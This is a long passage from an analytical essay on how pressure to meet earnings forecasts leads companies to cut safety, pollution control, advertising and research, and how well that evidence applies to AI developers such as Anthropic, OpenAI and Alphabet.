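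The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. In each case, an injury costs the company more, or costs it sooner. Caskey and Ozel think managers and workers chasing a target mostly lose sight of safety, but a manager who deliberately weighed the savings against the cost of injuries would produce the same pattern.

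Pressure from analysts does not seem to make workplaces more dangerous in general. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, by Bradley, Mao and Zhang, found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed. These companies also invested more in safety and were more likely to include safety clauses in the chief executive's pay contract. In the paper's published version, the link between analyst coverage and safety was stronger at companies with weak internal governance, which supports the idea that analysts act as outside monitors. Both findings could be right, because analysts might encourage better safety in most years while managers are still tempted to neglect it in years when earnings are close to the forecast.

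### Pollution control

Most of the cost of controlling pollution comes from running the equipment. In a 2005 government survey, American plants' running costs were more than six times the depreciation on their pollution equipment. A company that switches the equipment off immediately saves on energy, materials and labour, and the saving raises profit when the company sells the goods it made while the equipment was off.

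The chip maker Texas Instruments may have cut pollution treatment to meet its earnings forecast in 2009. It narrowly met the forecast, and that year it released an extra 6.4 tons of hydrogen fluoride, a toxic by-product of etching silicon. Chip makers usually remove the gas with scrubbers, which they can switch off and on. Treating the extra gas would have cost about $132 million, or 10 cents per share before tax, at an estimated $20.6 million a ton. That estimate relies on figures from Intel, though, and nobody outside Texas Instruments knows how much it saved or whether it switched off any scrubbers.

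To test for a wider pattern, accounting researchers used the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American plants report how much of each listed chemical they release every year. Their data covered 559 companies and 5,149 firm-years from 1994 to 2018. In outline, they estimated:

ln(1 + RELEASEᵢₜ) = β·SUSPECTᵢₜ + controls + company average + industry average for the year + εᵢₜ

RELEASE is the weight of chemicals in thousands of pounds. SUSPECT equals one if a company's EPS matched the forecast or beat it by up to two cents, which happened in about 12% of firm-years. Because of the company average, β compares a company's suspect years with its own other years. The estimate of β was 0.137. Because the equation uses logarithms, this means releases were roughly 15% higher in suspect years (e^0.137 ≈ 1.147). For the average company, which released 1.3 million pounds a year, that is about 194,000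 pounds more.

The researchers found no sign that the plants were producing more. Pollution also did not rise steadily with profit, since companies that missed the forecast by a wide margin or beat it by more than two cents released no more than those that just missed. The cost of goods sold also fell relative to sales in suspect years, which is consistent with spending less on pollution control.

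The same companies showed no detectable cut in research, advertising or overheads in those years. Someone who examined only their research budgets would have concluded that they had done nothing unusual to reach the target.

The link was weaker when the researchers used forecasts from earlier in the year. Terry, by contrast, found a step in research growth using forecasts made about a year before the announcement. Managers may have to decide on research sooner, while a plant can switch off a scrubber once the likely shortfall is clear. The pollution data are annual, so they can't confirm this.

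### Where someone is watching

Companies released no more lead or ozone in suspect years. Regulators continuously monitor the levels of these two pollutants in the air, whereas for most chemicals in the inventory, companies report their own totals the following year. The estimates for lead and ozone are less precise because fewer plants release them, but sulphur dioxide, which regulators also monitor continuously, showed no increase either. Companies released more of the other chemicals only into the air, not into water or as solid waste, perhaps because a gas is harder to trace to a particular plant.

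Evidence from China also suggests that enforcement matters. Smith School of Business' *Cooking the Books, Cooking the Planet* describes a study of listed Chinese manufacturers from 2003 to 2012. Companies that just met or beat forecasts emitted more sulphur dioxide relative to the size of their business, but only if the central government controlled them. Local environmental officials have little power over those companies.

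American companies with higher environmental ratings polluted less on average, but their pollution rose by a larger percentage when they narrowly met a forecast. Within a company, the increase was larger at plants with cleaner records. One explanation is that regulators and the public are more likely to overlook one bad year when the record is otherwise good.

The percentages exaggerate how much worse the highly rated companies behaved. A clean company that raises its releases from 100,000 to 120,000 pounds has increased them by 20%, while a dirty company that goes from 1 million to 1.1 million has increased them by only 10% but added five times as much pollution. The result is still a reason not to rely on a company's average record to predict what it will do when it is about to miss a target.

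### Advertising

Advertising is easier to observe because advertisements are public. *The use of advertising activities to meet earnings benchmarks* (Cohen, Mashruwala and Zach, 2007) draws on monthly figures for 2001 to 2005 from a company that tracks television, radio, print and online advertisements and estimates what they cost. These figures do not come from company accounts, so they are not distorted when a firm relabels its costs. The internet company America Online did this in the mid-1990s, when it recorded some advertising as an asset, and it later had to restate its results, with an effect of about $385 million.

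Cohen and colleagues estimated each company's normal advertising from its own history:

ADSₜ = θ₁·ADSₜ₋₁₂ + θ₂·(ADSₜ₋₁ − ADSₜ₋₁₃) + εₜ

ADSₜ is advertising in month t, divided by the previous year's sales. The equation predicts it from advertising in the same month a year earlier, weighted by θ₁, and the year-over-year change in the previous month's advertising, weighted by θ₂. On average, θ₁ was 0.80 and θ₂ was 0.26. Suppose a company with steady sales spent $10 million last December, $8 million last November and $9 million this November. Its expected spending this December is 0.80 × $10 million + 0.26 × $1 million, or $8.26 million. If it spends $7.5 million, its abnormal advertising is $7.5 million − $8.26 million, or −$0.76 million.

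In quarters when companies made a very small profit, they spent less on advertising than expected, by 0.12% of annual sales. That is $4.6 million for a company with the sample's average sales of $3.8 billion. Cohen and colleagues calculate that this is 41.5% of average quarterly spending on the media they tracked. But large companies dominate the dollar averages behind that percentage, and they advertised less relative to sales. If we instead use the typical ratio of advertising to sales, about 4%, and assume that around half of advertising spending went to the tracked media, the cut is closer to a quarter. Both estimates are much larger than the cut Terry found in research.

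The timing of the cuts casts some doubt on whether managers made them to meet a target. The cuts were no deeper in the third month of the quarter than in the first two. A company can change its advertising quickly, so a manager aiming for a target should wait until late in the quarter, when she knows how much she needs to save. Cohen and colleagues suggest that even advertising may take too long to cancel, or that the companies were responding to worse business conditions rather than aiming for a target. The evidence was also weaker for meeting analysts' forecasts than for avoiding a loss, and came entirely from the last quarter of the year. In the summary of the study published in 2010, they claimed that managers cut advertising to avoid losses and falls in earnings, but no longer included analysts' forecasts.

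Managers can also reach a target by advertising more, if the extra sales arrive before the quarter ends. Companies with high profit margins gain most from each extra sale. Among companies that just avoided a loss, those with higher margins advertised more in the third month of the quarter.

In *An Investigation of Earnings Management Through Marketing Actions*, Chapman and Steenburgh (2008) used supermarket till records to study soup makers' promotions. The later version of the paper reports that soup makers roughly doubled how often they used discounts, advertised offers and aisle displays when they had more reason to boost earnings. According to the published summary, they did this at the end of the financial quarter. Shoppers can store soup, so some were presumably buying early what they would have bought anyway. After periods of poor results, companies also moved displays from smaller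 brands to larger ones, which Chapman and Steenburgh take as a sign that someone above the brand managers made the decision.

So a company whose marketing spending is steady or rising may still be trying to meet its target. The soup manager spends more now, which reduces the next quarter's sales.

### Prices and customers

Stein counted low introductory prices as hidden investment. A manager who ends them earns more profit now but loses some customers later, and no line in the accounts would show this as a cut.

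Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2025), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effects of Short-Termism*, looked for such price rises using the same regression discontinuity method that Terry had used to study research spending. They studied markups, the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. Annual markup growth was 1.36 percentage points higher at companies that just met their forecast than at companies that just missed (standard error 0.63). In a smaller sample, they measured how positively chief executives spoke about customers in calls with analysts. Over two years, growth in that measure was almost 10 points lower at companies that had just met their forecast (standard error 3.9), so managers may have known they were putting future business at risk.

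Nobody can observe the markup on every product a company sells, so Errico and colleagues estimate it from the accounts. Their earlier draft, Errico, Lavia and Pollio (2023), in *Customer Capital and the Aggregate Effect of Short-Termism*, gives the formula:

markup = θ × sales / cost of goods sold

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to inputs in the company's industry. Suppose θ is 0.85, sales are $150 million and the cost of goods sold is $100 million, which gives a markup of 1.275. Raising prices enough to add $2 million to sales would increase the markup by 1.3%, but so would cutting costs by about $1.3 million while sales stayed the same, for instance by switching off pollution-control equipment. A higher estimated markup therefore doesn't prove that the company charged its customers more.

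The quarterly figures in the 2023 draft help a little. Sales grew about 1.1 points faster at companies that just met the forecast, and the cost of goods sold grew 0.3 points faster. Errico and colleagues concluded that prices were responsible because costs did not fall. But if those companies also sold more goods, the cost per item could have fallen while total costs rose. In the 2025 draft, they acknowledge that accounting changes may explain part of the gap and that their comparison does not measure a causal effect.

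The two drafts give opposite estimates of the effect on consumers. Both use a model of the whole economy to estimate what pressure to meet forecasts does. In the 2023 version, the pressure raised markups by about 8% and reduced consumers' welfare by 4%. In the 2025 version, it raised markups by only about 0.2%, and consumers' welfare rose by 1.2% because their extra income from company profits outweighed the higher prices. Because the estimates are so sensitive to the model, we can't tell whether consumers gain or lose overall.

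### Working back from harm to spending

Cuts to maintenance and training are especially hard to study because companies usually report this spending within larger totals. In a survey by Graham and colleagues, 80% of executives said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a target. Cuts in training could explain some of the injuries that Caskey and Ozel found, and poor maintenance could explain some of the toxic releases. But if a worker is hurt on a badly maintained machine after a twelve-hour shift, researchers can't tell from the injury record how much money the company saved, or on what.

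Counting harm also works only if the harm is common. Suppose companies that just meet a forecast have 12.5% more accidents than others, and accidents happen independently of each other. The table shows how many company-years a researcher would need in each of two equally sized groups for the expected gap in accidents between them to equal two standard errors.

| Accidents per company per year | With 12.5% more | Company-years needed in each group |
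|---|---|---|
| 370 | 416 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.125 | about 540 |
| 0.1 | 0.1125 | about 5,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.01125 | about 54,000 |

Real companies differ in much more than luck, so researchers would need larger samples than these. The first row corresponds to the injury rate at a company with 10,000 workers. If each company has a serious explosion or product recall once in ten years, researchers need more than 10,000 company-years, about twice as many as the American pollution study had. If each has one every hundred years, they need more than 100,000. A study of rare disasters could easily find nothing even if managers regularly cut the spending that prevents them, which is also a concern for alignment research.

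The comparison can also mislead when a cut does its harm years later. When a plant switches off a scrubber, its releases rise the same year. But if a company skips maintenance in 2009 and a boiler fails in 2012, the failure is recorded in 2012, when the company may have beaten its forecast comfortably. The comparison would then make the year of the cut look safe and might even suggest that companies are more careful when they are close to a target.

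Managers may cut more in areas these studies don't cover. The studies cover harms that happen often, appear quickly and must be recorded by law. The results on unions, workers' compensation and closely monitored pollutants suggest that managers cut less where they expect the harm to have consequences for the firm. If so, they have the most freedom to cut where harm is rare or takes years to appear, which is also where researchers are least likely to detect it.

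## Do the cuts destroy value or trim waste?

Cutting research to meet an earnings target probably harms some companies and helps others, and nobody has established which is more common. Companies that cut research to match last year's earnings tend to have lower profits and share returns afterwards, though they may already have been doing worse before the cuts. In another large sample, companies under pressure to meet forecasts later produced better patents, and the companies that cut their research budgets were mainly those with a poor record of turning research into patents. A cut that is good for shareholders can still be bad for everyone else, because much of the benefit of research goes to people outside the company that pays for it.

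### Share prices and profits after a cut

If a cut destroys value, the company should do worse in later years, and its shares should fall once investors understand what it gave up. In *Making Sense of Cents*, Bhojraj, Hribar and colleagues (2009) compared companies that missed analysts' forecasts but had high-quality earnings to companies that just beat forecasts with "low quality" earnings, raised by spending cuts and accounting adjustments. The companies that beat forecasts had better share returns at first, but over three years the pattern reversed.

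Companies that had cut discretionary spending to beat the forecast issued more new shares in the following year, and their insiders sold more of their own shares. Bhojraj and colleagues take this as a sign that managers knew the cuts were short-sighted. But insiders may sell after any rise in the share price, so the sales alone are weak evidence.

The measure of a cut was also crude. A company could count as having low-quality earnings if its research or advertising grew by less than the median that year. If the median company raised research by 10%, one that raised it by 8% would qualify. The definition included accounting adjustments too, which tend to reverse. A company that overestimates how many customers will pay has to report the loss later, so some of the disappointment could have come from these reversals even if companies lost no good projects.

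Tong and Zhang (2024), in *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, make the first of these criticisms and use a narrower test. They selected companies whose earnings before research and tax had fallen from the previous year by an amount that a research cut of 20% or less could offset. Bushee had chosen companies in a similar way.

Some of these companies cut research and at least matched last year's earnings, while others kept up their research and fell short. Tong and Zhang used data from 1996 to 2017 to compare how the two groups' shares performed in the five days around the earnings announcement.

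| | Cut research and matched last year | Kept up research and fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Firm-years | 825 | 1,753 |
| Average earnings per share compared with analysts' forecast | 10.6 cents above | 7.7 cents below |
| Average share return over five days | −0.8% | +0.5% |
| Average return minus the market's return | −0.9% | +0.2% |

The companies that cut research reported better earnings, but their shares did worse. After Tong and Zhang controlled for the earnings surprise and other news, the gap was 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points, or around $15 million for a company worth $1 billion. Investors could see the cuts because nearly every company had published its research spending in the earnings announcement.

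The penalty appeared only at companies with above-median ownership by institutions other than quasi-indexers, where returns were about 1.9 points lower after a cut. In the other half of the sample, the difference was 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. This result supports Bushee's earlier argument that institutions usually recognise a harmful research cut.

Over the next three years, the companies that had cut research also earned about 4.2 percentage points less on their assets each year than the others, and their annual share returns were about 3.5 points lower. In the first year, share returns were 7.7 points lower. If investors had understood the full effect of the cuts on the day of the announcement, later returns should not have suffered. They seem to have recognised only part of it, which makes the result more like the slow reversal that Bhojraj and colleagues found.

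But many of these companies cut research by far more than they needed to beat last year's earnings. The median company beat them by 12 cents a share, and only 162 of the 825 did so by less than three cents. Some of the rest may have been closing failed programmes or preparing for a bad year, in which case their profits would have fallen anyway. When Tong and Zhang limited the cutters to those that narrowly beat last year's earnings, returns around the announcement were still 1.5 to 2.7 points lower. However, their three-year results cover all the companies that cut, and they acknowledge they could not control for every difference between the two groups.

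Part of their evidence suggests that some cuts trim waste. They identified likely overspenders by comparing a company's market value, including its debts, with the value of its assets in the accounts. If the market value is no higher, investors see little benefit in the company's investments. At these companies the penalty disappeared, and returns were slightly higher after a cut than after no cut.

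If investors punish most research cuts, managers need some other reason to make them, and the annual bonus may be one. In a smaller sample of 375 firm-years, Tong and Zhang found that chief executives who cut research received bonuses roughly 94% higher than they would otherwise have been, and total pay about 15% higher. The bonus estimate is very imprecise, with a plausible range from about 15% to more than 200%.

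### Companies that do well after cutting

Gunny, by contrast, found that companies that had just met an earnings target and showed signs of real earnings management performed better in later years than companies that showed no such signs, whether the latter had missed the target or just met it. She suggested that meeting the target may bring benefits that help a company later, or that managers who expect good results meet the target to signal this to investors.

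Aghamolla and colleagues formally model the second idea. In their model, when managers know that a fall in the share price is temporary, they cut investment to convince investors that it will not last. Companies whose strength is already obvious don't need to do this, so they don't cut investment.

In this model, a company that cuts research may do well afterwards even though the cut destroyed value. The manager gives up worthwhile projects to get a share price that better reflects the company's prospects. Gunny's finding therefore doesn't prove that the cuts were harmless, because the companies might have done even better if investors had believed their managers without the cuts.

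In Terry's simulations, strong companies are more likely than weak ones to cut research and narrowly meet the target, and they later earn higher revenue and profit than other companies. The cuts can do serious damage across the economy even while the companies making them look healthy.

The evidence that cuts do harm has the same problem in the opposite direction. If managers cut research when they expect a few bad years, their companies will do badly whether or not the cut was a mistake. Comparing companies that chose to cut with those that didn't can't separate the effect of the cut from the effect of the bad years, so evidence from companies under pressure they did not choose is more useful.

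### Better patents after buyback pressure

*Innovation under Pressure* (2024) compares the patents of companies that would have narrowly missed the earnings forecast without a share buyback with those of companies that would have narrowly met it anyway. Almeida and colleagues used the same design to study investment. The 2024 study covers 2,312 companies between 1988 and 2015 that had applied for a patent in the previous two years. The table compares changes in the two groups from the year before the quarter to the year after, using the researchers' own conversions for citations and value.

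| Change in the following year, relative to companies that would have met the forecast | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Later citations of the company's new patents | 8 more |
| Market value of its new patents | $7 million more |
| Number of new patents | 0.2 more |
| Research spending | about 1% less |

These gains are small. The average company applied for about 45 patents a year, which would eventually receive 566 citations in total, so eight more citations is an increase of 1.4%. But any gain is surprising, because the companies spent less on research. The gains in citations and patent value lasted about three years and had largely faded by the fourth.

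To find out how companies managed this, the researchers grouped them by how many patents they had been producing per dollar of research. They added up five years of research spending, reducing older spending by 15% a year because knowledge goes out of date.

The more productive half did not detectably cut research spending, and its new patents received about 2.4% more citations. The less productive half cut research significantly, by about 1.5% of the average budget, with no detectable fall in patents. The researchers conclude that companies protect good research and cut what contributes little. We would expect this if free cash had let managers keep poor projects going, and having to pay for a buyback forced them to choose.

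The companies under pressure also moved into new areas. A larger share of their patents was in fields where they had never patented before, and those patents cited more earlier work that was new to the company. They also registered trademarks in more product categories. The gains came mainly from industries with short innovation cycles, such as computer storage, where a company can easily change direction. Innovation cycles are much longer in drug development.

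There are reasons to doubt that only poor research was lost. A company that keeps its inventions secret, or does basic research that rarely leads to patents, counts as unproductive by this measure. Many of the patents filed in the first year must also have come from work already under way when the pressure began. The researchers cite evidence that most patent applications follow within about a year of starting the research, and they found no drop in later years. But patents can't show what happened to research that would have taken ten years to pay off.

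Other kinds of company may respond less well. Almeida, Ersahin and three co-authors found in 2020 that the same kind of buyback can lower productivity at manufacturing companies, as *Innovation under Pressure* acknowledges. They attribute this to obstacles such as union bargaining, which can stop a manager from moving money to the best projects.

### Why Terry found fewer patents

Terry found that patent growth was 23% lower over four years at companies that had just met their forecasts. This seems to contradict these results, but the two studies sorted companies differently. A company that cut research to reach its forecast appears just above the line in Terry's data, while the companies under pressure in the buyback study are just below it. The companies with slower patent growth in Terry's study are therefore not the group that produced better patents in the buyback study.

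The managers also faced different decisions. A manager who must find two cents of earnings before the year ends has to cut whatever she can cut quickly, which may include a good project that needs expensive supplies that month. A manager who has met the target with a buyback and now needs to save cash has the following year to decide which projects to drop. The second manager would plausibly choose better, though neither study could observe individual projects.

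Another possibility is that the comparison group, companies just above the forecast, lost patents because they had cut good research to reach it. The companies below would then seem to improve by comparison. *Innovation under Pressure* checked for this and found no jump in research cuts at the forecast line during the quarter itself, which makes the explanation less likely.

The two estimates also differ greatly in size, but if the research cut accounts for only about 2 points of the 23% drop, as Terry's own estimates imply, the conflict with the small gains in the buyback study is modest. It seems that hurried cuts can interrupt useful work, while companies with time to choose what to cut can sometimes save money without producing fewer patents.

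### How a penalty can correct a manager's bias

These studies compare companies, so they can't show what would happen if nobody faced pressure to meet targets. Terry built a model to answer that question. He starts with a single company over two periods. Its manager likes research for its own sake, and the board uses the earnings target to restrain her.

The company spends W on research today and gets new products tomorrow. Its value is:

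Value = pM − W + pξWᵞ / R

Here p is the profit on each product, M is the number of products it already sells, and R is one plus the interest rate. ξ measures how productive research is. γ is between zero and one, so each extra dollar of research produces less than the one before. The company's value is highest when the last dollar of research brings in exactly one dollar of future profit, in today's money:

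pξγWᵞ⁻¹ / R = 1

The manager's pay rises with the company's value. She also gets a private benefit φ from each dollar of research, because running a larger operation brings prestige. If profit falls below the analysts' forecast, the board takes away an amount θ. She chooses research so that:

1 − φ + θ·f(W − Wᶠ) = pξγWᵞ⁻¹ / R

Wᶠ is the research spending that analysts expect. The function f gives the increase in the chance of missing the forecast for each extra dollar of research. The manager can't be sure whether she will miss it, because profit includes accounting noise that she can't predict. The left-hand side is what a dollar of research costs her personally. Her private benefit lowers this below a dollar, and the risk of a penalty raises it.

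Analysts understand all this and forecast her spending correctly, so W equals Wᶠ. The manager then chooses the best level of research for the company when:

θ·f(0) = φ

Suppose spending $W million on research brings in future profits worth $20√W million today. The best budget for the company is $100 million, which brings in $200 million. A manager who gets a private benefit worth nine cents from each dollar of research spending would spend about $121 million, which brings in $220 million. The extra $21 million brings in only $20 million, so the company loses about $1 million.

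Suppose the unpredictable part of profit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $20 million. Near the forecast, each extra $1 million of research then raises the chance of a miss by about two percentage points. If a miss hurts the manager as much as a $4.5 million fall in the company's value, those two points hurt her as much as the equivalent of a $90,000 fall in its value. That equals her private benefit from the extra $1 million, so she spends $100 million. If she owns 1% of the company, the penalty for a miss would be about $45,000.

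The penalty works without exposing any wrongdoing. Because analysts forecast correctly, half of all managers miss through bad luck and incur the penalty, and their fixed pay can make up for this on average. Investors in Stein's model also predict managers' behavior correctly, but managers there would invest the right amount without pressure, whereas in Terry's model they would invest too much. If φ were zero, the best penalty would also be zero.

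### Good for shareholders, bad for growth

The full model has many companies whose prospects change over time. Managers can adjust their accounts as well as their research spending, and they know some things about this year's profit that analysts don't. This makes the penalty less precise. A manager who sees that she will narrowly miss the target makes a sudden cut to research regardless of the quality of her projects, while one who is far from the target ignores the penalty.

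Terry chose the model's parameters so that simulated companies resembled real ones from 2003 to 2018 on twelve measures, including how profits bunch at the forecast. He estimates that managers value a dollar of research at about nine cents more than it is worth to their companies. Pressure to meet targets raises the cost of research to the manager by 2.4%, which offsets only about a quarter of that bias. Boards don't penalize missed targets more harshly because doing so would lead to more of the sudden cuts.

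Removing the pressure would reduce the average company's value by 1.25%, or about $189 million, and the median company's by $34 million. But the economy would grow by 2.047% a year instead of 2%, so output would be about 0.25% higher after five years and nearly 2% higher after forty. Terry calculates that people would value this as much as a permanent 1.1% rise in their consumption.

Shareholders gain and society loses because a company receives only part of the benefit of its research. Other companies build on its ideas, and customers often get more from a new product than they pay for it. In the example above, suppose every dollar that research earns for the company brings another 30 cents to other people. When the budget falls from $121 million to $100 million, the company gains about $1 million but everyone else loses about $6 million, so the manager's overspending had brought research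 closer to the level best for society.

So in this model, a cut that trims waste for the company can still destroy value for the economy, which would give a government reason to regret a cut that investors were right to welcome.

### What the estimates depend on

Terry re-estimated the model under different assumptions. These are some of the results:

| Version | Gain in firm value from pressure | Loss of welfare | Annual growth lost, in basis points |
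|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.25% | 1.15% | 4.7 |
| Research projects differ in quality | 0.60% | 0.55% | 2.3 |
| Growth matched to productivity (1.24% a year) | 0.44% | 0.37% | 1.8 |
| Some companies are unlisted and face no pressure | 1.07% | 0.94% | 3.9 |
| Companies with above-median research relative to sales | 1.71% | 1.47% | 6.0 |
| Companies with below-median research relative to sales | 0.57% | 0.50% | 2.1 |

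The effects are less than half as large if research is responsible for less of the economy's growth. They also halve if managers know which projects are good. Much of the remaining loss still comes from good projects because, in the model, companies with better projects spend more on research and so have more to cut when they need to reach a target. *Innovation under Pressure* suggests that real companies behave differently, since the productive ones kept up their research spending. If that is typical, even the lower estimates in the second row may be too high.

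The loss to society depends on how much a company's research benefits people outside the company. Economists widely accept that such benefits exist, but their size is uncertain.

The gain to shareholders is less well supported. Terry cannot observe how much managers enjoy research, so he infers it from how companies behave around their targets. In his model, boards choose the amount of pressure that is best for the company, and they have no reason to apply any unless the manager wants to overspend. Any evidence of pressure therefore counts as evidence that managers want to overspend. If the pressure came from investors instead, as in Stein's model, managers might cut good projects to meet targets without wanting to overspend. The pressure would then lower firm value, and the first column of the table would have the wrong sign for every version.

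Terry accepts that some pressure probably comes from financial markets. Other studies give mixed support to the idea that managers overspend. Tong and Zhang found no penalty for cuts at companies that seemed to be investing too much, but they did find one across the whole sample. Cremers and colleagues found that valuations fell at companies that had cut research, which also counts against the idea.

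The model also fits some features of real companies poorly. The correlation between research growth and sales growth is 0.67 in the simulation but only 0.17 in the data. Real companies evidently change their research budgets for many reasons that the model leaves out. The model's estimate of five basis points suggests that the effect could be large enough to matter, but the true figure is quite uncertain.

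### Does it matter for the economy as a whole?

Some scholars doubt that short-termism does much damage overall. Steven Kaplan, a finance economist at the University of Chicago, points out that critics have warned about it for decades. If American companies had been sacrificing their future all that time, their profits should have suffered by now, but profits have stayed high. Investors have also funded young companies that lose money for years, which they would be unlikely to do if they cared only about the next quarter.

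Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, makes a related argument. Research spending has risen across the American economy, and the stock market has put very high values on technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. When a large company returns cash to shareholders instead of investing it, they can put the money into other companies. A research cut at one firm could therefore help fund more research at another, and studies of individual firms would count only the cut.

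High profits are good evidence against the claim that short-termism has been ruining American companies. They are much weaker evidence against Terry's version, in which the pressure makes companies more valuable but leaves everyone else worse off. The effect he estimates would not be visible in national statistics either, since growth varies from year to year by far more than five basis points. Research spending can rise for decades and still be lower than it would have been without the pressure.

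Kaplan's argument about investors challenges the view that pressure damages the companies themselves. If listed companies were neglecting profitable research, a private buyer could take one over, restore the research and make money. Investors do fund patient companies, which suggests that such opportunities are limited. Some may still exist, because a buyer would have to know which abandoned projects had been good, and outsiders often can't tell.

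Roe's point that money can move elsewhere applies more directly to Terry's estimate. Listed companies did about 79% of private American research over his sample period, and when he allowed for unlisted companies that face no pressure to meet earnings targets, the estimated welfare loss fell only from 1.15% to 0.94%. But he fixed the number of unlisted companies in advance. His test therefore shows that their existing research doesn't remove most of the effect, but it doesn't measure how much new research they would start with money that listed companies had returned to shareholders. Specialised teams and knowledge are harder to move than cash, so some of the lost research would probably not reappear elsewhere.

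Celik and Tian (2022) estimated that short-termism changes firm value by about 1.5%, close to Terry's figure. However, an earlier version of Terry's paper inspired their exercise, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Nobody has measured the effect on the whole economy directly, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because every large listed company faces some version of the same pressure.

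If Terry is right, boards have little reason to relax the pressure, because their own shareholders benefit from it. Governments could pay for more research, and he says short-termism probably increases the subsidy needed. They could also let companies record research as an asset, so that cutting it would raise current profit by less. He warns that this might make company accounts less informative and raise the cost of capital, which could discourage some of the investment the change was meant to protect.

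## Does the evidence apply to AI developers that are private, unprofitable or newly listed?

The evidence applies fairly well to Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are listed and profitable and are expected to meet analysts' forecasts every quarter. It is harder to apply to Anthropic, which listed in November 2026, and hardest to apply to OpenAI, which was still private then. But private companies are not necessarily more patient, since in American tax data they spend less on research than similar listed companies do.

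### Which developers have an earnings target

| Developer | Position in late 2026 | Public earnings target |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Listed for years, profitable | Quarterly EPS forecasts |
| SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Listed since June 2026 | Forecasts for the whole group |
| Anthropic | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Too new to have a record of meeting or missing forecasts |
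| OpenAI | Private | None |

SpaceX raised $75 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Besides developing AI, it launches rockets and runs a satellite network, so a manager there who needed to raise earnings by two cents per share could do so in many places outside AI research. OpenAI may list as early as 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

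### Is Anthropic unprofitable?

The answer depends heavily on the measure. These are three results for the first half of 2026, when Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Net profit | −$80.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating income | +$1.6 billion |
| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion |

The first figure comes from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026), the second from WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and the third from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

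Most of the net loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that investors could convert into its shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and Anthropic had to report the increase as a loss. Over the first nine months of 2026, such changes made up $94.3 billion of a $104 billion net loss, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). No research cut could offset a charge that large. But Mowshowitz points out that the notes have in effect become shares, so the charge should largely disappear from later results.

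Adjusted operating income leaves out costs that a company considers unusual or unrelated to its operations, and often staff pay in shares. If analysts forecast this figure, Anthropic will have a target that a research cut could help it reach, as long as its adjustments don't also leave out research spending. At the close of its first day of trading, Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at $97.17 each, which implies roughly 13.4 billion shares. Two cents of earnings per share would therefore be about $270 million after tax.

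A year earlier, by contrast, Anthropic would have had to cut almost two-thirds of its operating expenses to break even. In 2025 it had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion and operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Like the company expecting $8 million in the earlier example, it could not have avoided a loss by trimming research, so it had little reason to try. A developer may face more pressure to cut research as it approaches profitability, even though it can better afford the research by then.

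### Private companies invest more in buildings and machines

If earnings targets make listed companies short-sighted, private companies should invest more. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2014), in *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, tested this with private companies' accounts from Sageworks, a database of figures that accounting firms supply about their clients. They expected private companies to face less short-term pressure because they usually have only a few owners, who often run the company too. In a Federal Reserve survey they cite, 94.1% of the larger private companies had fewer than ten shareholders.

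The study matched each listed company with the private company in the same industry that had the most similar total assets, provided the larger had less than twice the assets of the smaller. The resulting sample has 11,372 firm-years for each group, up to 2011. On average, the private companies increased their buildings, equipment and other fixed assets by 6.8% of total assets a year, compared with 3.7% for the listed companies.

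Private companies might simply have been investing too much, so Asker and colleagues also looked at how closely investment followed opportunities. They used sales growth as a sign of good opportunities and estimated, in outline:

Iᵢₜ / Aᵢₜ₋₁ = αᵢ + β·Gᵢₜ + δ·Gᵢₜ·PUBLICᵢ + controls + εᵢₜ

I is investment, A is total assets, G is sales growth, and PUBLIC equals one for a listed company and zero for a private one. The estimate of β was 0.118 and that of δ was −0.091, so the effect of sales growth on investment was 0.118 for private companies and 0.027 for listed ones. If two companies each had $100 million of assets and their sales growth rose by ten percentage points, the private one would invest an extra $1.18 million and the listed one an extra $270,000.

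The gap in responsiveness disappeared in industries where share prices do not react to earnings news, and it widened as the reaction grew stronger. Only the listed companies' behaviour varied with the strength of this reaction. This pattern is good evidence for short-termism, because a manager gains nothing by inflating earnings that investors ignore.

Asker and colleagues also studied companies that listed without raising new money, usually so that existing owners could sell shares. These companies invested less in the years after listing than in the five years before. This test separates the pressure of a listing from the cash it usually brings, though owners may choose to sell when they see good opportunities running out, which would also reduce investment.

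These results are hard to apply to AI developers. Sageworks does not report research spending separately, so the comparison of investment levels excludes research. Most of the matched listed companies were also small by stock market standards. The responsiveness figure for the largest tenth of listed companies was 0.162, higher than the figure for private companies. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are all in that top tenth, so this study gives no reason to think that they respond too weakly to opportunities.

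OpenAI is just as unlike the private companies in the study. Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist (2011) warned in an earlier draft, *Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms*, that companies with venture capital are not representative of private companies in general. Only around 4,000 of the six million private firms in the United States had such funding in 2007. The owner of a family manufacturer that pays for its own machines can ignore a bad year, but a developer that needs outside money for its next model has to persuade investors that it is doing well.

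### Listed companies spend more on research

Tax returns list research spending for both private and listed companies. Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021) used them to compare the two groups in *Investment differences between public and private firms*. They found that both groups invested similar amounts in physical capital, but listed companies spent roughly 50% more on research relative to their assets. If a private company with $100 million of assets spends $4 million on research, a similar listed company would spend about $6 million.

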